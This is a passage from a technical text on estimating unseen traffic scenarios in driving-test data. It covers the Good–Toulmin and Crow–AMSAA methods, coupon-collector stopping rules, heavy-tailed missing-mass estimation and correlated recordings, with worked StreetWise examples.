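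## Predicting what further recording will find

A developer deciding whether to send the cars out again may only need to know how many new conditions the next recording will probably find, not how many exist. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes richness, which is how much one could discover, from this number, which is how much one will discover. Predicting it doesn't require assuming a minimum probability, because classes too rare to appear in the first recording will mostly be absent from the next one too. The billion extra patterns with a combined probability of one in a million would add, on average, only 0.02 new patterns to another recording the size of StreetWise.

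### The Good–Toulmin formula

In 1956 I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin published a formula for the number of new classes in a further recording t times as long as the first, so that t = 0.1 means 10% more data. Suppose a class appears λ times on average in a recording of the original length. If its appearances are random and independent, it occurs exactly r times with probability e^(−λ)λ^r/r!, which is the Poisson distribution. In the further recording it appears tλ times on average. It is a new discovery if it is absent from the first recording and present in the second, which has probability

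e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−tλ)).

Writing 1 − e^(−tλ) as a power series turns this into

t × λe^(−λ) − t² × (λ²/2)e^(−λ) + t³ × (λ³/6)e^(−λ) − …

The factors after the powers of t are the probabilities that the class occurs once, twice and three times in the first recording. Added over all classes, they become the expected values of f_1, f_2 and f_3. Replacing these with the observed counts gives the estimate

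t·f_1 − t²·f_2 + t³·f_3 − …

For StreetWise, t = 0.1 means 2,341 further observations, or roughly two more drivers. The formula gives

16.3 − 0.77 + 0.04 ≈ 15.6,

and the remaining terms cannot change this by more than 0.04. The first term assumes that the drivers go on finding new patterns at the current rate of f_1/n. The second allows for the fall in that rate as they find them.

Eriksson derived the first prediction intervals for the formula. For t up to 1, the variance of the prediction error is approximately the prediction plus the sum of t^(2r)·f_r. For StreetWise this is 15.6 + 1.6 = 17.2, so the 95% interval runs from about 7 to 24 new patterns. Most of its width comes from chance in what the two drivers encounter. The interval assumes independent observations, so it is probably too narrow for successive traffic scenes.

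The formula also predicts the missing mass after the extra recording. The slope of the curve at t, divided by n, is the discovery rate at that point:

(f_1 − 2t·f_2 + 3t²·f_3 − …)/n = (163 − 15.4 + 1.3)/23,412 ≈ 0.64%.

Two more drivers would therefore reduce the missing mass from 0.70% to about 0.64%. This reduction is probably a better basis for a decision than the 16 new patterns, because a developer can compare it with the cost of the drives.

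### Extrapolating beyond twice the data

Corbet wanted to know what another two years of trapping would bring, so for him t = 1. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, reproduce the usual answer, which uses his counts up to f_15:

118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75 new species.

If Corbet had asked about four more years, t would be 2 and each term would have an extra factor of 2^r. The sum would be 8,388 after 13 terms, −188,220 after 14, and 8,388 after 15. The prediction for StreetWise would be even worse, because a single pattern that occurs 100 times would change it by 2^100, or about 10^30 patterns.

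The formula is still correct on average in the Poisson model, and Orlitsky and colleagues note that it is the only unbiased estimator there. But once t exceeds 1, the common classes have the largest coefficients, even though they provide almost no information about the absent ones. Small random changes in their counts then cause large errors in the prediction. Dropping the terms after some cut-off doesn't fix this, because in some distributions most classes occur about as many times as the cut-off, so the last term kept dominates the sum.

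Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted met this problem in 1976, when they estimated how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. His works contain 884,647 words, 31,534 of them distinct, and the estimate required extrapolating to far more text than he wrote. They used a standard method for making alternating series converge faster. It amounts to multiplying the r-th term by the probability of at least r heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(1 + t). The early terms hardly change, and those after the k-th disappear. For Corbet's four more years, k = 8 gives 136 new species and k = 9 gives 153. Both figures are believable, but the estimate clearly depends on the choice of k.

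Orlitsky and colleagues explained that the method works because the weighted sum is the average of many sums with different random cut-offs. The errors at successive cut-offs tend to have opposite signs, so averaging cancels much of the error. Their analysis also gives a rule for choosing k. When t = 2, the rule gives k = 8 for any collection of between about 4,100 and 16,400 butterflies. They obtained a better guarantee by changing the probability of heads to 2/(t + 2) and using a different k.

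They also found a limit on how far ahead any such method can predict. They divided the mean squared error by (nt)², the square of the largest possible number of new classes, and showed that smoothing keeps this normalized error below roughly n^(−1/t) for every distribution. No estimator can do better in the worst case than n^(−c/t), where c is a constant. The error shrinks as n grows if t is fixed, but not if t grows in proportion to log n, since n^(−1/t) with t = ln n is always 1/e. Without further assumptions, prediction is therefore reliable only up to some multiple of log n times the original data. For StreetWise, ln n is about 10.

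This limit describes what happens as datasets grow, and does not guarantee that StreetWise supports a tenfold extrapolation. For t = 2, their bound for the improved method allows a typical error of about 2,100 patterns, while Celin's grid has only 1,894 left to find. The bound is this loose because it must hold even for a road where nearly all of the 46,824 further observations are new.

Eriksson proposes a different set of weights, which a computer chooses to minimise a bound on the worst-case error. He tested nominal 95% prediction intervals on simulated samples of about 1,000 observations. The intervals ignored bias, and contained the true number of new classes in the following shares of runs:

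| Source of the samples | Smoothed Good–Toulmin, t = 2 | Eriksson, t = 2 | Smoothed Good–Toulmin, t = 5 | Eriksson, t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in *Hamlet* | 86% | 95% | 15% | 96% |
| American surnames | 48% | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| 5,000 equally probable classes | 79% | 95% | 10% | 78% |

A developer predicting the result of five times as much further driving should therefore not put an ordinary error margin on the smoothed Good–Toulmin estimate. Eriksson's own intervals also fell short for equally probable classes at t = 5.

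To look further ahead, one has to assume something about the rare classes. The usual assumption is a power law, under which the number of classes found grows as a fixed power of the amount of data. Eriksson estimates the exponent by f_1 divided by the number of classes found, a ratio that Corbet had already noticed seemed constant over time. For StreetWise it is 163/616 ≈ 0.265, and the predicted number of new patterns is

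616 × ((1 + t)^0.265 − 1).

The power law predicts 16 new patterns for t = 0.1, in agreement with Good–Toulmin, 124 for t = 1 and about 520 for t = 9. At about 200 times the original data, the curve reaches 2,510, the total number of patterns on the grid, and would keep rising, so the power law must fail before then. In Eriksson's tests on text, butterflies, messages, DNA fragments and trading cards, power-law predictions were not consistently better than the weighted sums, even when predicting far beyond the original data.

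### Timing each discovery

The methods described so far use the frequency counts at the end of a recording. The German project Real Driving Validation, which ran from 2022 to mid-2025, instead used the times at which new scenarios appeared. The reliability consultancy JHP developed the method with dSPACE, which coordinated the project. JHP's final report, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025), presents the method as a way to estimate the "unknown risk" in the safety standard ISO 21448.

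During a measurement campaign, software compares each recorded scenario with a database of known ones and time-stamps those without a match as new. JHP then fits the Crow–AMSAA model, which reliability engineers use to track a prototype through testing. A prototype fails less often as engineers correct the faults behind its failures. Similarly, new scenarios should become rarer as the database fills, because each can be new only once.

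In this model the expected number of discoveries by time T is

λT^β,

where λ sets the scale (and is unrelated to the λ in the Poisson derivation) and β sets the shape. If β = 1, discoveries continue at a constant rate, and if β is below 1, they slow down. The current discovery rate is the slope of the curve, λβT^(β−1). After N discoveries, the fitted value of λT^β is N, so the rate is

β·N/T.

The standard estimate of β is N divided by the sum of ln(T/T_i), where T_i is the time of the i-th discovery. If a 100-hour campaign finds new scenarios at hours 1, 3, 8, 20 and 50, the logarithms add up to 12.9, so β = 5/12.9 = 0.39. The discovery rate at hour 100 is then 0.39 × 5/100, or about one new scenario every 52 hours. The campaign's average of one every 20 hours would overestimate how often further recording finds new scenarios.

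JHP says it fully achieved its aim of developing a practical method. But the final report contains no fitted values and no test of how well the curve matched real discoveries. For the full account, it refers readers to an article by Jäger, Harlammert, De Candido and Yildiz in the trade journal *HANSER automotive*. A discovery rate is also not enough to support the claim that the method gives a usable estimate of risk, since many new scenarios are harmless.

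The fitted rate is closely related to the Good–Turing estimate. If we measure time in observations, T = n and f_1/n estimates the slope of the discovery curve. Under a power law the slope is β·N/n, so f_1 must be about β·N, and the two methods give about the same rate. The rate has the same form as the Bayesian estimate of the missing mass, with β in place of α. For StreetWise, a β of about 0.265 would therefore match the Good–Turing estimate, and a β of 0.5 would give a rate nearly twice as high.

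Such a disagreement would be informative because the methods use different parts of the data. Crow–AMSAA uses the order of discoveries, while Good–Turing uses how often each scenario recurs. A large gap between their estimates suggests that the power law is wrong, that neighbouring observations resemble each other, or that conditions changed during the campaign.

When the curve doesn't fit, the fitted rate can be too high or too low. If only a few scenarios exist and the cars have found them all, the true rate is zero, but β·N/T is still positive. If the cars enter a new town at hour 90 of the example and find five more scenarios at hours 91, 93, 95, 97 and 99, β rises to 0.76 and the fitted rate rises to one discovery every 13 hours, although the cars made one every two hours during the last ten hours. The fit spreads the sudden increase over the whole campaign and so underestimates how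 many more scenarios the cars will find in the new town.

If the team's database already held 1,000 hours of recordings, discoveries during the next 100 hours would arrive at an almost constant rate, and a fit that counted hours only from the start of the new campaign would give a β close to 1. Its estimate of the current rate might be about right, but its long-range forecast would miss most of the later slowdown. The team should count hours from the first recording that contributed to the database.

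Eriksson suggests testing any of these methods by predicting the later part of a recording from the earlier part. The data must stay in its original order. When he shuffled messages from a social network before testing, the prediction errors looked completely different, and good results on the shuffled data did not carry over to the real sequence. A driving team that shuffles its observations before testing a forecast would likewise miss errors that appear only in the real order.

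### A stopping rule for scenario types

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) propose a rule for when to stop recording. They start from the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many random stickers a child must buy to complete an album when some stickers are rarer than others. The stickers stand for scenario types, such as a lane change or a car cutting in.

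The developer calculates each known type's share of the R recorded scenarios, then adds one hypothetical undiscovered type with a chosen probability p_new and scales down the other shares so that the total is 1. A computer draws types at random with these probabilities until every type, including the hypothetical one, has appeared, and repeats this many times. S is the number of draws within which a chosen fraction τ of the runs finished. If R exceeds S and no new type has turned up, recording can stop.

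The method therefore needs p_new and τ in advance, and Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that suitable values are hard to choose. It also assumes independent scenarios. They tested it on four distributions, three of them fictional and one based on published American driving data with six scenario types. The table gives S for τ = 95%. The last row is the number of draws needed to see the imaginary type alone, calculated from (1 − p_new)^S = 0.05:

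| Distribution | p_new = 0.001 | p_new = 0.0001 | p_new = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 15 types | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Highway, 45 types | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| City, 6 types | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| City, 30 types | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Imaginary type alone | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

Hauer and colleagues conclude that the rarest type determines the result and that the number of known types hardly matters. When the imaginary type is the rarest, the simulation only reproduces the rule of three, S ≈ 3/p_new. The two highway results for p_new = 0.00001 are about 11% too high. This looks like a rounding error, because every known highway type would have appeared long before then.

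In the 30-type city, S is 46,007 even for p_new = 0.001, because fifteen known types have probabilities of only 0.0001 to 0.0005 and the simulation continues until they appear again. The time they take to reappear has no bearing on whether an unknown type exists, but it makes the rule stricter than it seems. A type that occurs once among R scenarios gets a probability of 1/R, and R draws have only a 63% chance of including it. With τ = 95%, R can exceed S only if every known type occurs at least three times. StreetWise, with its 163 singletons, would need about 189,000 observations to satisfy this rule, eight times as many as it has, and new singletons found during further recording would probably raise that number.

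Hauer and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion from a successful test. For the highway with 45 types and 50,000 scenarios, they state with 99% probability that no new type has a probability of 0.0001 or more. Like the rule of three for the cancer types, the calculation covers only one type chosen in advance. If there were a hundred such types, the chance that the data lacked at least one would be 49%. They do warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur in the mountains.

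### Judging completeness without counting classes

At TNO, de Gelder and colleagues applied their density-based measure to about 2,800 braking manoeuvres from 60 hours of driving by 20 people. They described each manoeuvre by its average deceleration, change in speed and final speed. They left out manoeuvres that ended in a full stop, because so many identical final speeds of zero would have distorted the error estimate.

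A technique called kernel density estimation places a small smooth bump at each manoeuvre and adds the bumps to form an estimated probability density. If f is the true density and g the estimate from n manoeuvres, the measure of incompleteness is

the average over possible datasets of ∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx.

The true density is unknown, so de Gelder and colleagues use the estimated density to approximate this error. The approximation has one part for detail that the bumps blur and another for random variation, which falls as n grows. In a test with artificial data, where they knew the true density, the approximation followed the real error but was consistently somewhat higher.

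The amount of braking data needed depended mostly on which parameters were assumed to be independent. With a permitted error of 0.003, about 800 manoeuvres were enough if deceleration was independent of the two speed parameters. If all three depended on one another, extrapolation gave about 28,000, or roughly 600 hours of driving. De Gelder and colleagues suggest a stricter limit of about 0.001 for analysing unusual cases. Extending their fitted curves to that limit gives about 54,000 manoeuvres if deceleration is independent and 13 million if it is not, though the larger figure is thousands of times the size of the dataset.

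This measure can help a developer generate realistic braking tests, but it detects missing conditions poorly. Squaring the error makes regions of low density contribute very little to the total. Suppose one braking manoeuvre in a thousand is emergency braking that slows the car without stopping it, and that these manoeuvres are spread evenly over a region of volume 1, with each parameter scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Leaving them all out would add only about 0.001², or one in a million, to the error. A dataset could therefore meet even the stricter limit without containing any of these emergency manoeuvres.

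## What heavy tails do to the estimates

Heavy tails increase the missing mass and make the number of classes impossible to estimate, but they make the missing mass easier to estimate. If a road has an endless supply of situations that almost never happen, no recording will include them all. People often see this as a reason to doubt all these methods, but they are confusing how large the missing mass is with how accurately a developer can estimate it, and with whether anyone can estimate the number of classes.

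### Power-law tails

Let ν(x) be the number of classes with a probability of at least x. A distribution has a heavy tail with index α, where α lies between 0 and 1, if for small x

ν(x) ≈ x^(−α) × ℓ(1/x).

Here ℓ is a slowly varying function, such as a constant or a logarithm, whose value hardly changes when a large argument doubles. Mathematicians call a tail of this form regularly varying.

The simplest example is a power law, in which the j-th most common class has probability proportional to j^(−1/α). With α = 0.5, the hundredth class is 10,000 times rarer than the first. With α = 0.8, it is only about 300 times rarer, so the rare classes together have a much larger share of the probability.

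In a geometric distribution, by contrast, the probability of each class is a fixed fraction of the one before. If the fraction is one half, the hundredth class has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. This is a light tail, and ν(x) grows only as the logarithm of 1/x.

### How slowly the missing mass falls

Under regular variation, the number of classes in the dataset grows as n^α and the missing mass falls as n^(α−1), apart from the slowly varying factor (Ohannessian and Dahleh, 2012, *Rare Probability Estimation under Regularly Varying Heavy Tails*).

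After n observations, most classes with a probability well above 1/n have appeared, and most of those well below it have not. The number of classes in the dataset is therefore roughly proportional to ν(1/n), and so to n^α. In a large dataset, a fraction α of these classes are singletons. Dividing the number of singletons by n gives the missing mass, which is proportional to n^(α−1).

To reduce the missing mass tenfold, the developer must multiply the data by 10^(1/(1−α)):

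| α | Classes found with ten times the data | Missing mass with ten times the data | Data needed for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.265 | 1.8 times as many | 18% of its former value | 23 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 32% | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times as many | 63% | 100,000 times |

The first row uses the α estimated from the StreetWise counts. To reduce the StreetWise estimate from 0.70% to 0.07%, a developer would need about 540,000 observations at this α, 2.3 million if α were 0.5, and 2.3 billion if it were 0.8. The objection is right that with a very heavy tail, more driving may be a hopeless way to reduce the missing mass.

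The objection is also right about richness. Under regular variation, ν(x) rises without limit as x falls, so there are infinitely many classes and richness estimators have no finite number to estimate. Even for a forest with a known number of species, their estimates are often far too low. A light tail doesn't necessarily help, since a geometric distribution also has infinitely many classes.

### Why heavy tails help estimation

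Additive error is a poor measure of accuracy for a quantity that shrinks towards zero. As Ben-Hamou and colleagues point out, always estimating zero, whatever the data, would eventually give a negligible additive error. Like Ohannessian and Dahleh, they therefore use relative error and call an estimator consistent if the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass tends to 1 as n grows.

For the Good–Turing estimator, the typical error divided by the missing mass is approximately

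√(f_1 + 2f_2)/f_1.

The number of observations cancels out, so the relative accuracy depends on how many singletons there are. Under a power law the formula simplifies to √((2 − α)/f_1). If α = 0.5, a typical relative error of 10% requires about 150 singletons, and an error of 1% requires about 15,000.

Two imaginary roads show the effect. On the heavy-tailed road, the j-th most common class has probability proportional to 1/j², so α = 0.5. On the light-tailed road, each class is half as probable as the one before.

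| Road | Observations | Average missing mass | Average number of singletons | Typical relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail | 100 | 6.9% | 7 | 47% |
| Heavy tail | 10,000 | 0.69% | 69 | 15% |
| Heavy tail | 1 million | 0.069% | 691 | 5% |
| Light tail | 100 | 1.4% | 1.4 | 118% |
| Light tail | 10,000 | 0.014% | 1.4 | 118% |
| Light tail | 1 million | 0.00014% | 1.4 | 118% |

The light-tailed road has about 1.4 singletons on average, however long the recording runs, because by the time one rare class has recurred, only about one new class has appeared. About 19% of its datasets have no singletons, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero even though the true missing mass is positive.

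In percentage points, however, the estimate is more accurate for the light-tailed road. With 10,000 observations, its typical error there is 0.017 percentage points, compared with 0.10 on the heavy-tailed road. The light tail is a problem only for a developer who needs to know whether the missing mass is, say, one in ten thousand or one in a hundred thousand.

Ohannessian and Dahleh proved that the ratio of the Good–Turing estimate to the missing mass tends to 1 for every regularly varying distribution with α between 0 and 1. They also showed that, for geometric distributions that fall steeply enough, the probability that the estimate is exactly zero does not vanish as n grows. *Consistent estimation of the missing mass for feature models* (2019) extends the convergence result to data in which one observation can have several features, such as a drive with both rain and a tunnel.

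Ben-Hamou and colleagues give weaker conditions for consistency. The expected number of singletons must grow without limit, and the expected number of classes seen twice must grow no faster. Some tails much lighter than a power law meet these conditions. If the j-th class has probability proportional to q^√j, with q between 0 and 1, the number of singletons grows only as the logarithm of n. The relative error still tends to zero, but extremely slowly.

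The other extreme is α = 1, where almost every class in the dataset is a singleton and the missing mass falls more slowly than any power of n. Ben-Hamou and colleagues call this a relatively "easy" case because the missing mass varies little around its average. A developer will therefore find the missing mass easiest to measure when the tail is heaviest, although that is also when it is hardest to reduce.

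*On consistent estimation of the missing mass* shows that under a power law, the relative error of the Good–Turing estimator shrinks as n^(−α/2), and that no other estimator achieves a faster rate for all power laws. The developer doesn't need to know α to get this rate. Halving the relative error takes about 190 times the data at α = 0.265, 16 times at α = 0.5, and about six times at α = 0.8.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* reports accurate Good–Turing estimates in simulations with a geometric distribution. These results don't contradict the failure for geometric distributions, because they support additive accuracy but don't test whether the ratio tends to 1. The simulated distribution had 100 classes, each 5% less probable than the one before, and its tail falls so gently that a sample of 200 contains about 18 singletons on average. The missing mass is then about 9% and the typical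 error about 3 percentage points, or a third of the true value. An error of a third shrinks in percentage points as the sample grows, and averaging over 100 trials, as the paper did, hides most of it.

### No estimator works for every distribution

Replacing the Good–Turing formula with another estimator would not eliminate failures like the one on light tails. In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) proved that for every estimator, there is some distribution on which the relative error does not tend to zero.

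A weaker version of Mossel and Ohannessian's result is easy to prove. Suppose two roads each have one common class and one rare class, and the rare class has a probability of one in a billion on the first road and one in a trillion on the second. A recording of any realistic length from either road will contain only the common class, so the estimate will be the same for both, although one missing mass is a thousand times the other. This argument works only for a fixed number of observations, because a long enough recording from either road would include the rare class. To prove the stronger version, Mossel and Ohannessian had to find a single distribution on which the estimator keeps failing however much data accumulates.

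They started with the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They kept the first class whole and split each later one into two, giving one part a quarter of its probability and the other three quarters. Two roads might differ only in how they divide one of these pairs, say trams and tractors, with combined probability s. On road A, trams get s/4 and tractors 3s/4, while on road B the shares are reversed. On both roads, all the later pairs together also have probability s.

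Suppose a dataset contains every class more common than this pair, and also a tram, but no tractor and nothing rarer. The missing mass is then

- on road A: 3s/4 + s = 1.75s
- on road B: s/4 + s = 1.25s

The dataset is the same for both roads, so any estimator must give the same answer for each, and no answer can be within a sixth of both true values. Mossel and Ohannessian chose the sample size for each pair so that such a dataset has a probability of at least 0.0002 on either road, no matter how rare the pair is. They then went through the pairs in order, each time choosing the division on which the estimator fails. This produces one distribution on which the estimator fails at larger and larger sample sizes.

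With their constants, the theorem guarantees only that the relative error exceeds 0.01% with a probability above 0.01%, which would matter little to a developer. They say they made no real effort to improve these figures, and later proofs give a much stronger result. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* draws the distribution at random from a Dirichlet process, which produces tails that fall roughly geometrically. Given the data, the missing mass is then nearly exponential with a mean of 1/n, whatever the frequency counts, so even the best possible guess is within 10% of the truth only about 7% of the time.

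Favaro and Naulet (2023) used the same approach in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* to prove that the failure can be almost certain. For any estimator and any relative error below 100%, some distributions make the error exceed that level with probability arbitrarily close to 1, at arbitrarily large sample sizes. They applied this work to a DNA profile that matches a suspect but is absent from the police database, where the strength of the evidence depends on a ratio of very small probabilities.

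Mossel and Ohannessian conclude that "heavy tails are both necessary and sufficient" for estimating the probabilities of rare events. "Necessary" is too strong, at least in the usual sense of a heavy tail. They note that it is enough for the expected number of singletons to grow without limit, which also happens with the lighter q^√j tail. They also show that one can consistently estimate the missing mass of a distribution known to be geometric. The method estimates the distribution's single parameter from the average of the observations, then calculates the probabilities of the absent classes. This requires numbered classes with a known order of probability, which traffic patterns don't have.

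The theorem also has a version for measurements. Given the hardest braking in a recording, a developer may want to estimate the probability that the next manoeuvre will involve harder braking. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no method can do this with a small relative error for every distribution, even with unlimited data. Engineers who extrapolate to extreme values therefore have to assume something about the shape of the tail.

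None of this contradicts the distribution-free upper limits on the missing mass, which bound the difference between the estimate and the truth. With 23,412 observations from the light-tailed road, the sharper of those limits would be about 3%, which is valid but about 500 times the average missing mass of 0.006%. The general framework that Feldman and colleagues published in 2026 also gives a new proof that the additive error shrinks, but it does not bound the ratio of the estimate to the truth. A developer who only has to show that the missing mass is below a target can use an additive limit without knowing how heavy the tail is.

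### Estimating the index

Eriksson's estimate of the power-law exponent is f_1 divided by the number of classes in the dataset. This ratio also estimates α, because a share α of the classes in a large dataset are singletons. For StreetWise, this ratio is about 0.265.

Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that the same reasoning works for higher counts. Among the classes that occur at least r times, a share of about α/r should occur exactly r times, so each r gives another estimate of α. The StreetWise counts give three:

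| r | Classes that occur exactly r times | Classes that occur at least r times | Estimate of α | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 163 | 616 | 0.265 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 77 | 453 | 0.340 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 43 | 376 | 0.343 | 0.05 |

Under a pure power law, the three estimates would be about equal. The estimate based on singletons, which reflects the rarest patterns, is lower than the other two by nearly twice the standard error of the difference. A finite grid could cause this, because it eventually runs out of rare patterns. Dependence between neighbouring observations could also cause it, by moving rare patterns from f_1 to f_2. The difference could also be due to chance, so the counts neither confirm the power law nor clearly reject it.

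Ohannessian and Dahleh suggest a less volatile estimate. They divide the data into about √n blocks of √n observations, calculate the ratio in each block and average the results. For StreetWise, each block would have about 150 observations. The singletons in such a block are mostly patterns with probabilities of around one in 150, so the average describes patterns much more common than the singletons in the full dataset. The average matches the ratio from the full dataset only if the power law holds across that whole range of probabilities.

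The ratio of singletons to observed classes can be calculated for any dataset, even one without a heavy tail. If there are 100 equally probable classes, 100 observations include about 63 of them on average, and about 37 of those appear only once. The estimate of α is then 0.58, even though no class is rare. With 1,000 observations there would usually be no singletons, and the estimate would fall to zero. Under a real power law, the ratio settles at a positive value as n grows, so a developer should plot it against n before relying on it.

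Like the missing mass, the index depends on the classification. With at most three vehicles per scene, the estimate of α for the same StreetWise drives is 5/294, or 0.017.

### Pitman–Yor models

Bayesian statisticians can build a power law into a prior. The usual choice is the two-parameter Poisson–Dirichlet distribution, also called the Pitman–Yor model, which Pitman and Yor proposed in 1997. When its index α is between 0 and 1, it generates random distributions that almost surely have regularly varying tails with that index.

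The Pitman–Yor prior with its second parameter set to zero gives the Bayesian estimate of the missing mass, αK/n, where K is the number of classes in the dataset. The model subtracts a fixed amount α from the count of every class and assigns the total to the absent classes, so a class that occurs r times has probability (r − α)/n. With α = f_1/K, the estimate of the missing mass equals Good–Turing's, but the two methods treat singletons differently. The Pitman–Yor model counts a StreetWise pattern that occurs once as 0.74 of an occurrence, compared with 0.94 under the Good–Turing rule. The values differ because StreetWise has 77 patterns that occur twice, whereas a power law with α = 0.265 predicts about 60.

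The model also gives a full beta distribution for the missing mass, with parameters αK and n − αK. For StreetWise, the mean is 0.70%, and the missing mass has a 95% probability of being below 0.79%. This limit is far lower than the distribution-free limit of 3.7%, but the improvement comes from assuming that the model is right and that α is exactly 0.265. If α were 0.30, about two standard errors higher, the mean alone would be 0.79%. A careful analysis would give α its own prior, which would widen the distribution.

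According to Mossel and Ohannessian, early Bayesian models of word sequences used Dirichlet priors, which have light tails, and were not very effective. The Pitman–Yor models that replaced them worked better, and researchers noticed that their results closely followed Good–Turing. Mossel and Ohannessian find the similarity unsurprising, because word frequencies have heavy tails and any two methods that estimate the missing mass consistently must eventually agree. Linguists could check the power law against very large collections of text, but a developer with one driving dataset has much weaker evidence for it.

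### Beyond the observed range

No finite dataset can confirm that a power law continues among classes much rarer than 1/n. It can't confirm the total number of classes (richness) either, because a dataset the size of StreetWise would probably look the same with or without a billion negligible patterns. If there were infinitely many such patterns, with α = 0.8 and a combined probability of one in a billion, the missing mass would eventually fall very slowly, but almost every dataset of that size would still look the same as it would without them.

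Favaro and Naulet proved more generally that, for any distribution and any value of α, there are heavy-tailed distributions with index α arbitrarily close to it. Assuming regular variation therefore does not guarantee any particular accuracy after a given number of observations, even if α and the slowly varying function are known. A consistent estimator's relative error eventually becomes small, but for some heavy-tailed distributions this may take far more observations than anyone will collect.

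A stronger assumption gives a guarantee. If ν(x) stays within a specified margin of a pure power law for every x, not only in the limit, Good–Turing achieves the n^(−α/2) rate with explicit constants, and no estimator can improve on that rate. But the assumption also covers classes that have never appeared, so a developer has to justify it from knowledge of how the conditions arise.

This matters most for long forecasts. The power law predicts that reducing the StreetWise missing mass from 0.70% to one in a million would take 3.9 billion observations if α = 0.265 and 16 billion if α = 0.34, the value based on patterns that occur twice. Both forecasts are too high for Celin's grid. After n independent observations, a pattern of probability p contributes p(1 − p)^n to the expected missing mass, and this contribution is at most about 0.37/n for any p. For 2,510 patterns the total is at most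 about 923/n, so 923 million observations would be enough to bring the expected missing mass down to one in a million. A developer whose classification has no fixed list of patterns cannot correct the forecast in this way.

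## Recordings that are correlated or selectively collected

The estimates and limits so far assume that the observations are independent draws from the driving the developer wants to know about. Most recordings break this assumption, both because observations made close together resemble each other and because engineers or software choose which ones to keep.

### Repeated frames

Suppose a team records 1,000 separate 20-second scenes at 10 frames a second. Fifty of the scenes each contain a situation that appears in no other scene, such as a tram or a fallen tree, and that stays in view throughout. If the team counts scenes, f_1 = 50 and the estimated missing mass is 5%. If it counts frames, every class occurs at least 200 times, so there are no singletons and the estimate is zero, even though the repeated frames add no information about situations the team has never recorded.

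Counting frames also makes the upper limits too low, because they depend on n. The sharper distribution-free bound adds 15 percentage points for 1,000 observations but only 1.0 for 200,000. The 95% limit from frames would therefore be 1.0%, a fifth of the estimate from scenes. A hold-out test has the same problem. If 50 fresh scenes contain nothing new, the rule of three gives a limit of 6%, but the same scenes counted as 10,000 frames give 0.03%.

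Frame data usually still contains a few singletons, but many of them are labelling errors, as when a vehicle's measured position jumps across a line of Celin's grid for one frame.

The StreetWise data are a milder case. Twenty drives of about 50 minutes each produced 23,412 observations, or one every 2.6 seconds on average. We can check the resulting dependence by counting how many of the 77 patterns that occur twice have both occurrences in the same drive. If the observations were independent, we would expect about one in twenty, or four patterns. If there were 40, the Good–Turing estimate of 0.70% would be too low.

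### Counting each class once per drive

The simplest remedy is to treat each drive as one sample and record only whether each class appeared in it. Ecologists call these incidence data. Let m be the number of drives, Q_1 the number of classes that appear in exactly one drive and Q_2 the number that appear in exactly two. The feature version of Good–Turing then predicts Q_1/m new classes in the next drive.

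Every StreetWise singleton appears in exactly one drive, so Q_1 is at least 163 and the prediction is at least 163/20, or about eight new patterns. Patterns that recur only within one drive would raise both. If all 120 patterns that occur two or three times were each confined to one drive, Q_1 would be at least 283 and the prediction at least 14.

Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, a study of software testing, use two further formulas for incidence data. One is a slightly lower estimate of the number of new classes in the next unit:

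(Q_1/m) × (m − 1)Q_1/((m − 1)Q_1 + 2Q_2).

The other, known as Chao2, is the incidence version of Chao's lower bound. It puts the number of missing classes at

((m − 1)/m) × Q_1²/(2Q_2).

For example, if StreetWise had Q_1 = 220 and Q_2 = 90, the first formula would predict 10.5 new patterns in the next drive. Chao2 would give a lower bound of 255 missing patterns, compared with 173 from the original bound.

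These formulas count classes. To estimate the missing mass instead, the developer can leave out one drive at a time and count the observations in it whose class appears in no other drive. For StreetWise, the total must be at least 0.70% of all observations. If each of the 120 patterns that occur two or three times appeared in only one drive, it would be at least 1.9%.

Counting drives instead of observations makes the sample much smaller, because StreetWise has 23,412 observations but only 20 drives. Even if another 20 drives contained nothing new, the 95% upper limit on the chance that the next drive contains a new class would be about 14%. The drives also all follow the same route, so they are independent only as samples of driving on that route. A developer who wants to cover the Dutch road network has a sample of one route, however many people drive it.

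### Thinning and resampling

Another remedy is to thin the data by keeping only observations far enough apart to be nearly independent. Keeping one observation a minute would leave about 1,000 from StreetWise, but the thinned dataset contains fewer classes, so its missing mass is higher. Under the power law with α = 0.265, it would be about 7%, ten times the estimate for the full dataset. A developer who plans to use all the recordings would therefore get an estimate for the wrong dataset. Thinning also can't remove the correlation caused by conditions that last a whole drive, such as the driver and weather.

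Resampling whole drives keeps all the data and changes only the margin of error. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws twenty drives at random with replacement, recalculates the estimate and repeats this many times. It works badly for singletons because drawing a drive twice turns each of its singletons into a class that occurs twice, and a given drive has only a 38% chance of being drawn exactly once. It is safer to delete one drive at a time and see how much the estimate changes. With twenty drives, the standard error from this method is uncertain by roughly 16%, even in favourable conditions.

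For a hold-out test, a standard formula from survey statistics shows how much information the correlation removes. With b observations per drive and a correlation ρ between any two of them, n observations are worth about

n/(1 + (b − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ describes whether two observations from the same drive tend to be both new or both familiar. A StreetWise drive has about 1,170 observations, so a correlation of only 0.01 would reduce 23,412 observations to about 1,800. With ρ = 0.1 they would be worth about 200.

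### What is proved for Markov sequences

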